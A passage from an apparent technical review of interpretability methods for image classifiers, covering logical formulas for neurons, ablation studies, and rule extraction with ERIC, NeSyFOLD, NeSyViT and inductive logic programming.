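| A ∧ B | 110000 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| (A ∧ B) ∨ C | 111011 | 3 | 5 | 3/5 |
| C ∧ ¬A | 001000 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| (C ∧ ¬A) ∨ B | 111100 | 3 | 4 | 3/4 |

Concepts A and B each cover the first two locations, but each also covers some where the neuron is inactive. They have none of these extra locations in common, so the formula "A AND B" excludes them all and fits the neuron better than either concept alone.

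Mu and Andreas could not try every formula with 1,105 concepts, so they used beam search. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length. They applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, since the search only accepts a longer formula if it scores higher, and most of the mismatch remains even with the longer formulas.

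Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 random neurons and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% of these neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Most of these neurons' formulas combined related words, such as words to do with bathrooms. In others, the words had little in common but the images did. For example, the neuron described by "cradle or bus or fire escape" responded to vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. A few neurons responded to a special case of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

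The remaining 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. How a neuron is classified depends on whether the inspector notices what those things have in common. Someone who missed the rails would have counted that neuron as polysemantic too.

The formulas also helped to predict errors. One neuron that contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole" responded to non-blue water, so Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a photograph blue. The prediction changed to "grotto" in this network and in several others trained on the same data, which suggests a bias in the training photographs. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made ResNet-18 classify it as a clean room, but not all the other networks made this mistake. These edits are better evidence than a high IoU because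 they test how changing a feature in the formula affects the classifier. But they are a few chosen examples, and some of the results depended on the size and position of the pasted object.

Neurons with a higher IoU tended to be active on images that the classifier got right (a correlation of 0.31). In a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. A formula that describes a neuron well therefore doesn't show that the neuron does something sensible, since the best-described neurons in the language model responded to shortcuts, such as the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

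### Guaranteeing the best formula

Beam search can discard the beginning of the best formula because it scores badly on its own. If the search keeps only one formula at a time in the six-location example, it starts with B, moves to A ∧ B, and stops there because adding C in any way lowers the score. The best formula, (C ∧ ¬A) ∨ B, begins with C ∧ ¬A, whose IoU is only 1/3. A slightly wider beam would find it in this example. With the 1,198 concepts that La Rosa and Gilpin use, however, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Until their work, no one knew how often beam search missed the best one.

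They make the full search manageable by rewriting the IoU as

IoU = I / (|N| + E)

where I is the number of locations that the formula and the neuron share, and E is the number of extra locations that only the formula covers. The size of N is fixed, so only I and E matter. La Rosa and Gilpin split both counts into locations with exactly one label and locations with several. At a location with one label, the effect of each operator is certain. "Or" always keeps it, "and" always removes it because the second concept can't be there, and "and not" keeps it if it belongs to the first part of the formula.

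Where labels overlap, the counts for two concepts don't reveal how many locations they have in common, but they do set limits. For A ∧ B, the number of shared locations with several labels lies between

max(I_A + I_B − n, 0)  and  min(I_A, I_B)

where I_A and I_B are the numbers for each concept alone, and n is the number of such locations at which the neuron is active. In the example, locations 1, 2, 5 and 6 have several labels and the neuron is active at two of them. So n, I_A and I_B are all 2, and both limits are 2. The answer is exact without comparing A and B location by location. On real images the limits usually leave a range.

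Similar calculations give an upper and a lower limit on the IoU that a partial formula could reach with further concepts. The upper limit is optimistic because it assumes that the most helpful concepts are available for each image separately, even if no single concept helps that much in every image. The algorithm continues with the formula that has the highest upper limit and drops any formula whose upper limit is below the best lower limit found so far. Since the upper limits are never too low, the algorithm cannot drop the best formula.

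For the ResNet neurons on Broden, the algorithm estimated limits on the IoU of about 130 million formulas per neuron but calculated the exact IoU for only 47 on average. This took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search. A beam search guided by the new limits took two minutes.

"Best" here means best among formulas of up to three concepts, each used once and added one at a time. In the six-location example, (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ ¬A) would match the neuron perfectly, but the search excludes it because it uses A twice.

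With Broden's overlapping labels, roughly 10 to 40% of the beam-search formulas differed from the best ones, depending on the network:

| Network | Formulas that differ | Of these, same IoU | Average IoU, beam search | Average IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The averages cover only the neurons for which the two formulas differ. La Rosa and Gilpin count some formulas as non-optimal even though these have the same IoU as the best one. Without these ties, the shares are about 7%, 23% and 28%.

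They include these ties because the wording can still mislead. One beam-search formula was "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so there is no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which applies the dining room exclusion only to flowers.

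The improvements in IoU are tiny, but the formulas can look very different. For one ResNet neuron, beam search found "(bed and not black) or pillow", with an IoU of 0.0435. The best formula was "pillow or pool table or swimming pool", with 0.0466. A reader would conclude from the first formula that the neuron detects bedding and from the second that it is polysemantic, although the scores differ by only 0.003. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that quite different formulas can have similar scores. For such neurons, listing all formulas with an IoU close to the maximum would be less misleading than giving only the best one.

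### Labels from a class hierarchy

Unlike the methods above, concept induction doesn't need outlined concepts and isn't limited to the words in the annotations. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. They labelled the neurons in a 64-neuron layer near the output, where each neuron produces one number per image instead of a map.

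For each neuron, they collect a set P of images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and a set N of images that activate it to at most 20%. They also use a knowledge base, K, with a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They link each image to the hierarchy through the names of its objects, which come from ADE20K. A program then looks for an expression that, according to K, applies to every image in P and to none in N. The expressions are in description logic, a family of formal languages for defining classes. For example, "Footboard ⊓ chain" applies to images that contain a footboard and a chain. Because K also records which classes belong to broader ones, an expression can include a general term that no annotator wrote down.

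A perfect expression rarely exists, so the program ranks candidates by coverage:

coverage = (images in P that fit + images in N that don't fit) / all images in P and N

The top expressions all had a coverage above 0.96, but an expression can score this high just by describing something rare. Such an expression almost never applies, so it is correct about nearly every image in N, and N was larger than P. "Paper towels and jar", for example, had a coverage of 0.999.

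Dalal and colleagues tested each neuron's label on new pictures. They searched Google Images for the label, ran 80% of the results through the network, and accepted the label if at least 80% of these pictures activated the neuron. Neuron 1 had the label "cross walk", and 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (89%) activated it, compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels. Many of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate it were computer-generated. None of the new pictures for "paper towels and jar" activated the neuron with that label.

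Of the 50 neurons that were active at all, 20 passed. In a statistical test on the pictures held back from this step, activations were significantly higher for pictures that matched the neuron's label than for other pictures for 19 of the 20 labels. The exception was "building", probably because most of the other pictures activated that neuron too.

The test may be easier to pass than it looks. According to the paper's captions, a picture activates a neuron if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the reported averages fit a threshold of zero much better. The test's separate 80% pass mark also doesn't account for how often other pictures activate the neuron. "Central reservation" passed with 96% of its own pictures, although 85% of the others also activated the neuron. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, a longer account of the same project, Dalal,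 Rayan and colleagues accept that such false positives make a label unreliable. Even neuron 1, the crosswalk neuron, has this problem. If one picture in ten showed a crosswalk, only about a quarter of the pictures that activate the neuron would show one.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 the object lists for P and N and asked what distinguished them. Its labels passed for 27 neurons, more than with concept induction, but they were broader and often repeated. Only 14 were distinct, compared with 19 from concept induction. The three neurons below had passing labels from both methods. The percentages show the share of pictures for the label that activated the neuron, and the share of other pictures that did.

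| Neuron | Concept induction | Own / other pictures | GPT-4 | Own / other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk | 89% / 29% | street scene | 92% / 30% |
| 41 | open fireplace and coffee table | 89% / 16% | living room | 95% / 42% |
| 49 | footboard and chain | 89% / 67% | bedroom | 96% / 36% |

The "other" pictures come from different searches for the two methods, so small differences mean little. The more specific label seems better for neuron 41 and the broader one for neuron 49. The test doesn't show whether neuron 1 responds to crosswalks or to streets, because that would require pictures of streets without crosswalks. Dalal and colleagues consider concept induction the better method because it produces more distinct labels and its reasoning can be inspected, though people found GPT-4's labels easier to understand.

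### Whether the classifier uses the neuron

A good match between a neuron and a formula doesn't show that the neuron affects the prediction, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof. One way to test for an effect is to set the neuron's output to zero.

In early experiments, removing neurons that respond selectively to one class hardly changed a network's overall accuracy, and some researchers concluded that interpreting such neurons could be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the effect on each class separately. Removing one neuron from a network with 365 scene classes lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but the loss was concentrated in a few classes, and accuracy on some of them fell sharply.

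*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extended this to groups of neurons. The four most important of a layer's 512 neurons for the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, but reduced accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Results were similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

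So a class can depend heavily on a few neurons with sensible labels. This is fairly strong evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that their labels are accurate, because setting the "snow" neuron to zero removes its response to everything, including anything its label leaves out. Image edits like the blue water are better suited to testing the label.

A label can leave out much of a neuron's behavior because it describes only one range of activations, which is the top 0.5% for Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas. The network also uses the weaker activations, which may follow a different pattern. Concept induction similarly ignores images that activate a neuron to between 20% and 80% of its maximum. An earlier method by La Rosa and colleagues groups a neuron's activations into several ranges, so that each can have its own formula. This describes the neuron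 more fully, but it produces a lot of formulas to read for a large layer.

### One neuron or many

If a concept is spread over several neurons, no formula for a single neuron will capture it. Dalal and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from all 64 neurons together, much as TCAV does. These classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy across the 69 concepts from concept induction. Only 6% of the fire hydrant pictures activated the neuron labelled "fire hydrant", but the linear classifier for hydrants was right about 92.5% of its test images. For "spatula and nuts", the figures were 2% and 91%. The layer clearly contained information about these concepts, but not in the neurons labelled with them.

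This suggests that many concepts are easier to find in a group of neurons than in one, although the network may not use those directions, since a linear classifier can pick up information that the network ignores. In Bau and colleagues' rotation test, however, mixing the neurons made concepts harder to find. Both results can hold because some concepts line up with single neurons and others don't. A failed label is therefore weak evidence that the network hasn't learned the concept, and rules that refer to many filters at once have an advantage over formulas for a single filter.

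The answer also depends on the type of network. Yamauchi and colleagues, for example, needed a sparse autoencoder for a vision transformer but not for a convolutional network. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only convolutional networks. Their algorithm would work on any neuron whose activity one can map onto the image, but they leave open how to do that for a transformer. They also point out that an autoencoder can show that a layer has learned "table" and "chair", but not which neuron responds to them or how that neuron combines them.

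## Turning a trained network's filters into a set of rules

A formula for one neuron describes what that neuron responds to, but not how the network combines it with others to choose a class. Rule extraction tries to describe that step. Researchers run the training images through a trained network and convert each filter's output into "present" or "absent". They then learn rules that predict the class from these values, and name the filters after the objects they respond to.

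### ERIC: a decision tree over filters

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extracted rules from VGG16, a convolutional network whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters. The paper used five kinds of road scene (desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street) and trained a separate network on each of the ten possible combinations of three.

ERIC adds up the absolute values in a filter's map (its L1 norm) and compares the sum with the filter's average over the n training images. Filter k counts as present in image i if

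‖A_ik‖ > (1/n) Σ_j ‖A_jk‖

where A_ik is the filter's map for that image. "Present" therefore means "more than usual for these photographs". If nearly every photograph shows some sky, a sky filter will still count as absent in many of them.

A decision tree then learns to predict the network's output from the 512 bits. Each branch splits the images by the bit of the filter that best separates the classes, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. Because the tree is trained on the network's outputs rather than the true classes, good rules should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

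Townsend and colleagues varied the layer, from the eighth to the thirteenth, and the depth of the tree, from one to five. Accuracy and fidelity (here the share of images on which the rules and the network agree) both rose with deeper trees, which use more filters. Both tended to rise with later layers, since the rules then replace less of the network. Both were higher at the tenth layer than this trend would suggest, possibly because a pooling step condenses that layer's maps before thresholding.

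With the thirteenth layer and a depth of five, the rules were about ten percentage points less accurate than the network on average, but the loss varied widely. These are three of the ten combinations, with accuracy on validation images:

| Classes | Network | Rules | Filters used | Literals in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 80.8% | 80.7% | 48 | 196 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.8% | 89.4% | 33 | 127 |
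| Driveway, forest road, street | 89.7% | 68.9% | 47 | 181 |

Even in the first row, the nearly equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity.

ERIC can also extract rules for how the filters in one layer depend on those in the layer before. As the researchers chained these rules across more layers, accuracy fell and the number of literals grew exponentially.

The researchers named the filters by hand, after looking at the ten photographs that activated each one most. Some names were easy, such as "crowd" and "tree tops". One filter responded to forest scenes with no obvious common feature, and they called it "TreesMisc". With these names, one rule reads

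crowd ∧ ¬grass → street

This rule would be a poor definition of a street, but it works when the only alternatives are desert roads and forest roads. One test photograph shows people in a forest with no grass in view, and both the rule and the network classified it as a street. Townsend and colleagues show three shared mistakes like this. The mistakes suggest that the rules capture how the network decides, but three selected photographs are weak evidence. Editing the people out of the picture would be a better test.

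### NeSyFOLD: default rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, follow the same steps with a different threshold and a different rule learner, and they automate the naming. Their threshold for each filter is

θ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

of the filter's norms over the training images. They use the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which gives a strong response in one place more weight than a weak response everywhere.

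The rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, produces default rules, which hold in general but can have exceptions. The standard example is that something flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review, illustrate NeSyFOLD's output with the rule that an image shows a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow and no sink. Here is an invented training set that would lead to this rule:

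| Training images | bed | pillow | sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bedrooms | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 living rooms with cushions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 dining rooms whose tablecloths activate the "bed" filter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 bathrooms that open onto a bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FOLD-SE-M adds one condition at a time to keep the bedrooms and exclude the other rooms. (The real algorithm ranks conditions with a more elaborate measure than the plain counts used here.) "Bed" keeps all 40 bedrooms and lets in 25 other images, compared with 30 for "pillow" and 35 for "not sink". Adding "pillow" reduces the 25 to 10. The user sets a limit on the ratio of wrongly to correctly covered images. If the limit is 0.3, the algorithm stops here, because 10/40 is 0.25. It then swaps the two groups and looks for a rule that covers the 10 bathrooms but not the 40 bedrooms, which is "sink". The result is

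```
target(X, 'bedroom') :- bed(X), pillow(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- sink(X).
```

where "ab1" stands for the first abnormal case. Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Such a program is called a stratified answer set program, which means that no condition depends on its own negation, directly or through other rules.

To classify a new photograph, NeSyFOLD runs it through the network up to the last convolutional layer and compares the norms with the stored thresholds. The numbers are again invented:

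| Filter | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Norm for this photograph | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 14.0 | 1 |
| pillow | 6 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1 |
| sink | 8 | 6 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0 |

The rule applies, so the answer is "bedroom". The logic interpreter s(CASP) can then print the justification: "bed" and "pillow" hold, and nothing proves ab1 because "sink" does not hold. Here, "does not hold" means only that the sink filter stayed below its threshold, and the photograph may well contain a sink.

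Thresholding discards how far each filter's norm is from its threshold. In the example, the pillow filter only just counts as present and the sink filter only just counts as absent, but the rule treats both as certain. If the sink filter's norm were 9.1, the rule would no longer apply. The network's later layers receive the full maps, so such a small change might barely affect their output.

When there are several classes, NeSyFOLD goes through the rules from top to bottom and uses the first one that applies. A later rule therefore has the unstated condition that none of the earlier rules applied.

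### Rule-set size and fidelity

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on VGG16 networks that classify rooms, road scenes or 43 types of German traffic sign. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, a method that makes each class depend on fewer filters by reinforcing a few and penalising the others. Each cell in the table below gives fidelity, accuracy and size (the total number of conditions in the rules).

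| Classes | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 93%, 92%, 28 | 93%, 92%, 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 82%, 81%, 118 | 85%, 84%, 49 | 87%, 86%, 16 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 65%, 63%, 171 | 67%, 64%, 131 | 70%, 67%, 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 39%, 36%, 208 | 46%, 42%, 131 | 49%, 44%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

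For two or three classes of room, the rules summarize the network fairly well. For ten, even the best rule set disagrees with the network on half the images, so it hardly explains what the network does. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to thresholding, because more classes require more filters and thresholding each one loses information. The rules themselves may also be too simple. Training an unrestricted classifier on the same thresholded filter outputs would separate the two causes, but neither the ERIC nor the NeSyFOLD experiments include this test.

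The comparison with ERIC is less clear than it looks in the table, because the two methods were applied to different trained networks. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its scores from earlier papers. For desert roads, driveways and highways, NeSyFOLD's rules were 79% accurate and ERIC's 75%. But NeSyFOLD started from a network with 89% accuracy and ERIC from one with 83.6%, so ERIC lost slightly less accuracy. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, both lost about four points. The appendix to Padalkar, Wang and Gupta's earlier version of *NeSyFOLD* (2023) covers eight more combinations of road scenes, and ERIC's rules were more accurate on two of them.

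NeSyFOLD has a clearer advantage in size, with 60 conditions to ERIC's 176 for the first of these combinations and 26 to 127 for the second. Part of this difference may come from the counting method. Each of ERIC's rules is a complete path through a tree and makes sense alone, whereas a NeSyFOLD rule applies only when the earlier rules have failed, and the count leaves out that implicit condition.

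For a given network, shorter rules usually have lower fidelity, as ERIC's experiments with tree depth showed, but how much lower depends on the task. In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) applied ERIC to a network that classifies faces as male or female. Rules with at most three literals reached 91.1% fidelity. The network was 93.0% accurate and the rules 87.3%. However, this task has only two classes, and the photographs all show faces from the front.

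Elite BackProp seems to avoid the trade-off. It changes the network so that fewer filters are enough to describe it, which cuts the average size from 120 to 36 while fidelity rises slightly, from 78% to 80%.

### One name for many filters

The rules work just as well with numbers instead of names, so fidelity provides no evidence that the names are right. NeSyFOLD names a filter by comparing its most active regions with the outlined objects in ADE20K, using the ten images that activate the filter most. This resembles Network Dissection, but the score is different. Padalkar and colleagues call it IoU, although their formula is

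score = |N ∩ C| / |N|

where N is the filter's active region and C the area of the concept. Dividing by N alone favours things that fill much of the picture. Suppose a filter is active on 100 pixels, 60 of which belong to a large building of 5,000 pixels and 30 to a small car that lies entirely inside the region. The building scores 0.6 and the car 0.3. With the true IoU, the car would still score 0.3, but the building only about 0.01.

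This may be one reason why so many filters get the same name. In a rule set for desert roads, forest roads and streets, 15 of the 18 filters are called "building", with a number to tell them apart. One of the rules is

```
target(X, 'forest_road') :- building8(X).
```

A building isn't plausible evidence for a forest road. The rule may still be accurate for the network, since filter "building8" presumably responds to something else that is common on forest roads, but a reader can't tell what. Retraining with Elite BackProp gives a much more readable set of six rules that mention only buildings, trees and sky.

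Shorter rule sets can still be confusing. In one for classifying rooms, the first rule labels an image a kitchen if "cabinet2" is present, unless "cabinet1" is absent and "bed1" is present. Without the numbers, the exception could never apply, because a cabinet would have to be both present and absent. The two cabinet filters evidently respond to different things, but their labels don't include the difference, which the reader needs to know to understand the rule.

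*Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) introduces a version of NeSyFOLD that first groups filters with similar maps. This grouping should reduce duplicates, though it wouldn't help with filters that share a name but behave differently.

Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by inspecting test images that the rules had classified correctly. A name can contain several concepts, and a setting controls how many. They counted a name as right if they could see at least one of its concepts in the filter's active region. As expected, names with more concepts were counted as right more often, since each extra concept is another chance for a match.

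Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas describe a related method in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*. They use heatmaps to crop the important parts of each image, list the filters that are most active there, and search for sets of filters that often occur with a class. To test whether the filters matter to the network, they set those in a class's rules to zero. For VGG16, zeroing about ten filters per class lowered average accuracy over the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 71.6% to 45.7%, while zeroing ten random filters lowered it only to 71.4%. The effect was smaller for ResNet-50, where accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.6%.

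So the filters in these rules matter, although this doesn't show that the network combines them as the rules describe. The filters are also still hard to name. One pair responded to similar patterns in artichokes, pineapples, sea anemones and bees, and another pair responded mostly to fish but also to ambulances.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no filters to threshold. They compute class scores from an extra vector, but its individual numbers rarely stand for a single concept, so thresholding them would produce bits that are hard to name.

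Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, change the network instead. Their method, NeSyViT, removes the final classification layer and feeds the extra vector into a new "sparse concept layer" of 128 neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1. They borrow the idea of keeping most outputs near zero from sparse autoencoders, but they don't train the layer to reconstruct its input. They start from a transformer trained on ImageNet and train the modified network to minimise

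L = α L_contrast + β L_entropy + γ L_sparsity

The contrastive term makes the layer's outputs similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. For image i it is

L_i = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

where z_i is the image's normalised output vector, P the set of other images of the same class in the batch, and τ a constant. The entropy term pushes each output z towards 0 or 1, because −z ln z − (1 − z) ln(1 − z) is 0.69 at z = 0.5 but only 0.20 at z = 0.95. The sparsity term is the average output, so it is lowest when few neurons are active. After training, every output above 0.5 becomes a 1, and FOLD-SE-M learns rules from the bits as before.

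| Classes | Standard transformer | NeSyViT | Size of rule set | NeSyFOLD's size after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99% | 100% | 2 | 12 |
| 3 rooms | 98% | 99% | 3 | 16 |
| 5 rooms | 90% | 98% | 5 | 30 |
| 10 rooms | 76% | 94% | 14 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 51 | 99 |

Rules are rarely more accurate than the standard network, but here they are 18 points more accurate for ten rooms. This gain seems more likely to come from the new training objective than from the rules. An ordinary classification layer on the retrained network might do as well or better, but Padalkar and Gupta do not report this comparison.

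The rule sets are so small that they may explain very little. They have roughly one condition per class, and the training encourages each neuron to respond mainly to one class. If a neuron responds to all bedrooms, its activations will overlap with beds in the labelled images, and it will be named "bed". The rule "bedroom if bed" could then simply mean "bedroom if the bedroom neuron is active". One could test this by showing the network a bed in a shop or on a street.

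The three-room rule set is 99% accurate, but some of its neurons have unreliable names. It answers "bedroom" if "bed" is present. Otherwise, it answers "bathroom" if a neuron called "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is inactive, and failing that, "kitchen" if "refrigerator" is present. Padalkar and Gupta inspected the images associated with the three neurons and found that only the bed neuron responded consistently to what its name describes. The other two responded to mixtures of features.

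### Whether the rules still explain the same network

ERIC and the basic version of NeSyFOLD leave the network's weights unchanged, so one can compare their rules directly with the original network. Elite BackProp adds 50 rounds of training before the extraction. Padalkar and colleagues don't specify which network they then used to calculate fidelity, though the retrained one seems more likely. If so, the scores don't measure how well the rules describe the original. If the rules agree with the retrained network on 87% of images, and the two networks agree with each other on 90%, the rules could agree with the original on anywhere from 77% to 97%. Even 97% agreement would not show that the original relied on the same filters, because the retraining is meant to change which filters matter.

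This is a problem for a hospital that wants to know why its existing network flagged certain scans, but it matters less to someone choosing a new classifier, who can use the rules themselves to make the decisions. Accuracy then becomes more important than fidelity, and the justification that s(CASP) prints is the reasoning that actually produced the class from the bits.

Padalkar and Gupta present NeSyViT in this second way, as a classifier with a logical decision layer, and do not report its fidelity to the standard transformer. The rules show exactly how the classifier gets from the bits to a decision, but what the bits mean is still uncertain. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) describes the same problem in systems that combine neural networks with prewritten logical rules. Training such a system only on class labels does not guarantee that its concepts have their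 intended meanings, and the system can reach high accuracy with concepts that mix unrelated things. NeSyViT is also trained without concept labels, and its concepts are named only afterwards.

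## Learning rules about how parts are arranged

The rules that ERIC and NeSyFOLD extract only describe which filters are active. Such rules can separate kitchens from bedrooms, but not a face from the same face with its nose and mouth swapped, because both pictures contain the same parts. A vase can also have a handle and a spout, so recognizing a teapot depends partly on whether the spout is opposite the handle. Expressing this arrangement in a rule requires first-order logic, as in the toy rule for towers.

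A rule about how parts are arranged can be faithful only if the classifier depends on their arrangement, and classifiers differ greatly in this. Ghorbani and colleagues' network recognised some classes from parts pasted at random positions. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. In one order the patches might form a wolf, and in another an elephant. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, and guessing among the nine classes would succeed about 1% of the time. A vision transformer with ordinary supervised training got 24% of the pairs right. SigLIP, a similar transformer trained on images with text, got 78%, although the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet.

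### From activations to facts about a face

Rabold and colleagues built a dataset called Picasso, in which two classes of faces differ only in how their features are arranged. They took photographs of faces, covered the features with a skin-like texture, and pasted in eyes, noses and mouths, either in the right places or shuffled. Since the correct faces also have pasted features, traces of editing don't distinguish them from the shuffled ones. They trained three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50) to tell correct faces from shuffled ones. All three were more than 99% accurate on 1,998 test pictures.

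The researchers next located the parts in the network's activations. For each of the concepts "eyes", "nose" and "mouth", they trained small linear detectors on about 450 pictures with the part outlined. A detector slides a window over a layer's activation maps and predicts at each position whether the window lies over the part. Different training runs gave somewhat different detectors, so the researchers averaged several. The match with the true outlines was modest, with an IoU of 0.35 for the eyes in VGG16 and at least 0.22 for every part and network.

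A rough match can be enough, because the method reduces each part to a point. It keeps the largest connected region that the detector marks (or the two largest, for the eyes) and takes the midpoint. Part A then counts as "top_of" part B if A is higher up and

|x_A − x_B| ≤ 2 |y_A − y_B|

so the horizontal distance may be at most twice the vertical one. "Left_of" works the same way with the directions exchanged.

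Suppose the eyes are at (80, 90) and (144, 90), the nose at (112, 130) and the mouth at (112, 170), in pixels from the top left corner. The left eye is 32 pixels to the left of the nose and 40 pixels above it, so it is both left_of and top_of the nose. It is also 32 pixels to the left of the mouth, but 80 pixels above it, so it is only top_of the mouth.

### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that finds logical rules from examples. It starts with a set of positive examples, E⁺, a set of negative examples, E⁻, and background knowledge, B, which here consists of the facts about the parts. It looks for a set of rules, H, such that

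B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

where ⊨ means "logically implies". In practice, ILP programs often accept a few exceptions.

Rabold and colleagues used an ILP program called Aleph. The positive examples were pictures that the network had classified as faces, and the negative ones were pictures that it had rejected, whatever their true labels. Aleph picks one positive example and writes the most specific rule that fits it, which can include every known fact about its parts. It then searches for a rule that uses only some of the first rule's conditions and covers many positive examples and few negative ones. It removes the positive examples that the new rule covers and repeats the process with one of those left.

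The researchers gave Aleph 100 of the test pictures, 50 from each predicted class, choosing those on which the network was least certain. For VGG16, it found a single rule:

```
face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
           contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth),
           top_of(A, B),
           contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).
```

That is, F is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. With the invented coordinates from before, the rule gives these results:

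| Picture | Nose above mouth | Something above nose | Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct face | true | true | yes |
| Mouth and left eye swapped | false | true | no |
| Nose and right eye swapped | true | false | no |

The rule doesn't mention eyes and ignores one of the four parts, but it is still sufficient. If the two eyes are interchangeable, there are 12 ways to put the four parts in the four positions, and only the correct one satisfies the rule.

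Aleph found the same rule for ResNeXt-50. The rule for AlexNet requires a part that is above both the nose and the mouth and to the left of the nose, but it doesn't require the nose to be above the mouth. In the example, it would still reject a face with the nose and mouth swapped, but only because the left eye would then be too far above the nose to count as left of it.

Fidelity, the share of the 1,998 test pictures on which the rule and the network agree, was 99.60% for VGG16 (8 disagreements), 99.75% for ResNeXt-50 (5) and 99.05% for AlexNet (19). The test pictures include the 100 that Aleph learned from, but these are too few to affect fidelity much.

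The high fidelity is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had defined the classes by the arrangement of the parts. Each network was more than 99% accurate, so a correct definition of a face would agree with it on more than 99% of the pictures, even if someone wrote the definition without examining the network. The experiment shows that one can recover the positions of the parts from the activations, but not that the network compares these positions. If the faces are all in roughly the same place, a network could get the same results by checking for a nose near the centre of the picture and a mouth near the bottom. Moving a whole face to one side would help to distinguish the two explanations, since it leaves the relations between the parts unchanged.

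### CoReX: relations between a network's own filters

The Picasso detectors require someone to choose the concepts and outline them in hundreds of pictures. CoReX, a method from *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by treating each filter in the last convolutional layer as a concept.

To find where a filter matters, CoReX traces the class score back through the network. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance R, to the units in the layer before, in proportion to what they contributed:

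R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ] R_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5 from it. Setting the relevance of all but one filter to zero and propagating the rest back to the pixels produces a heatmap for that filter alone. Relevance can be negative, when a filter is evidence against the class.

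CoReX drops the filters with low relevance, draws polygons around the relevant regions of the others, and records how the polygons relate. It has two dozen relations, including "above", "overlaps", "contains" and "close to". Aleph then learns rules that separate the class from a similar one. This is an example for teapots and vases:

```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
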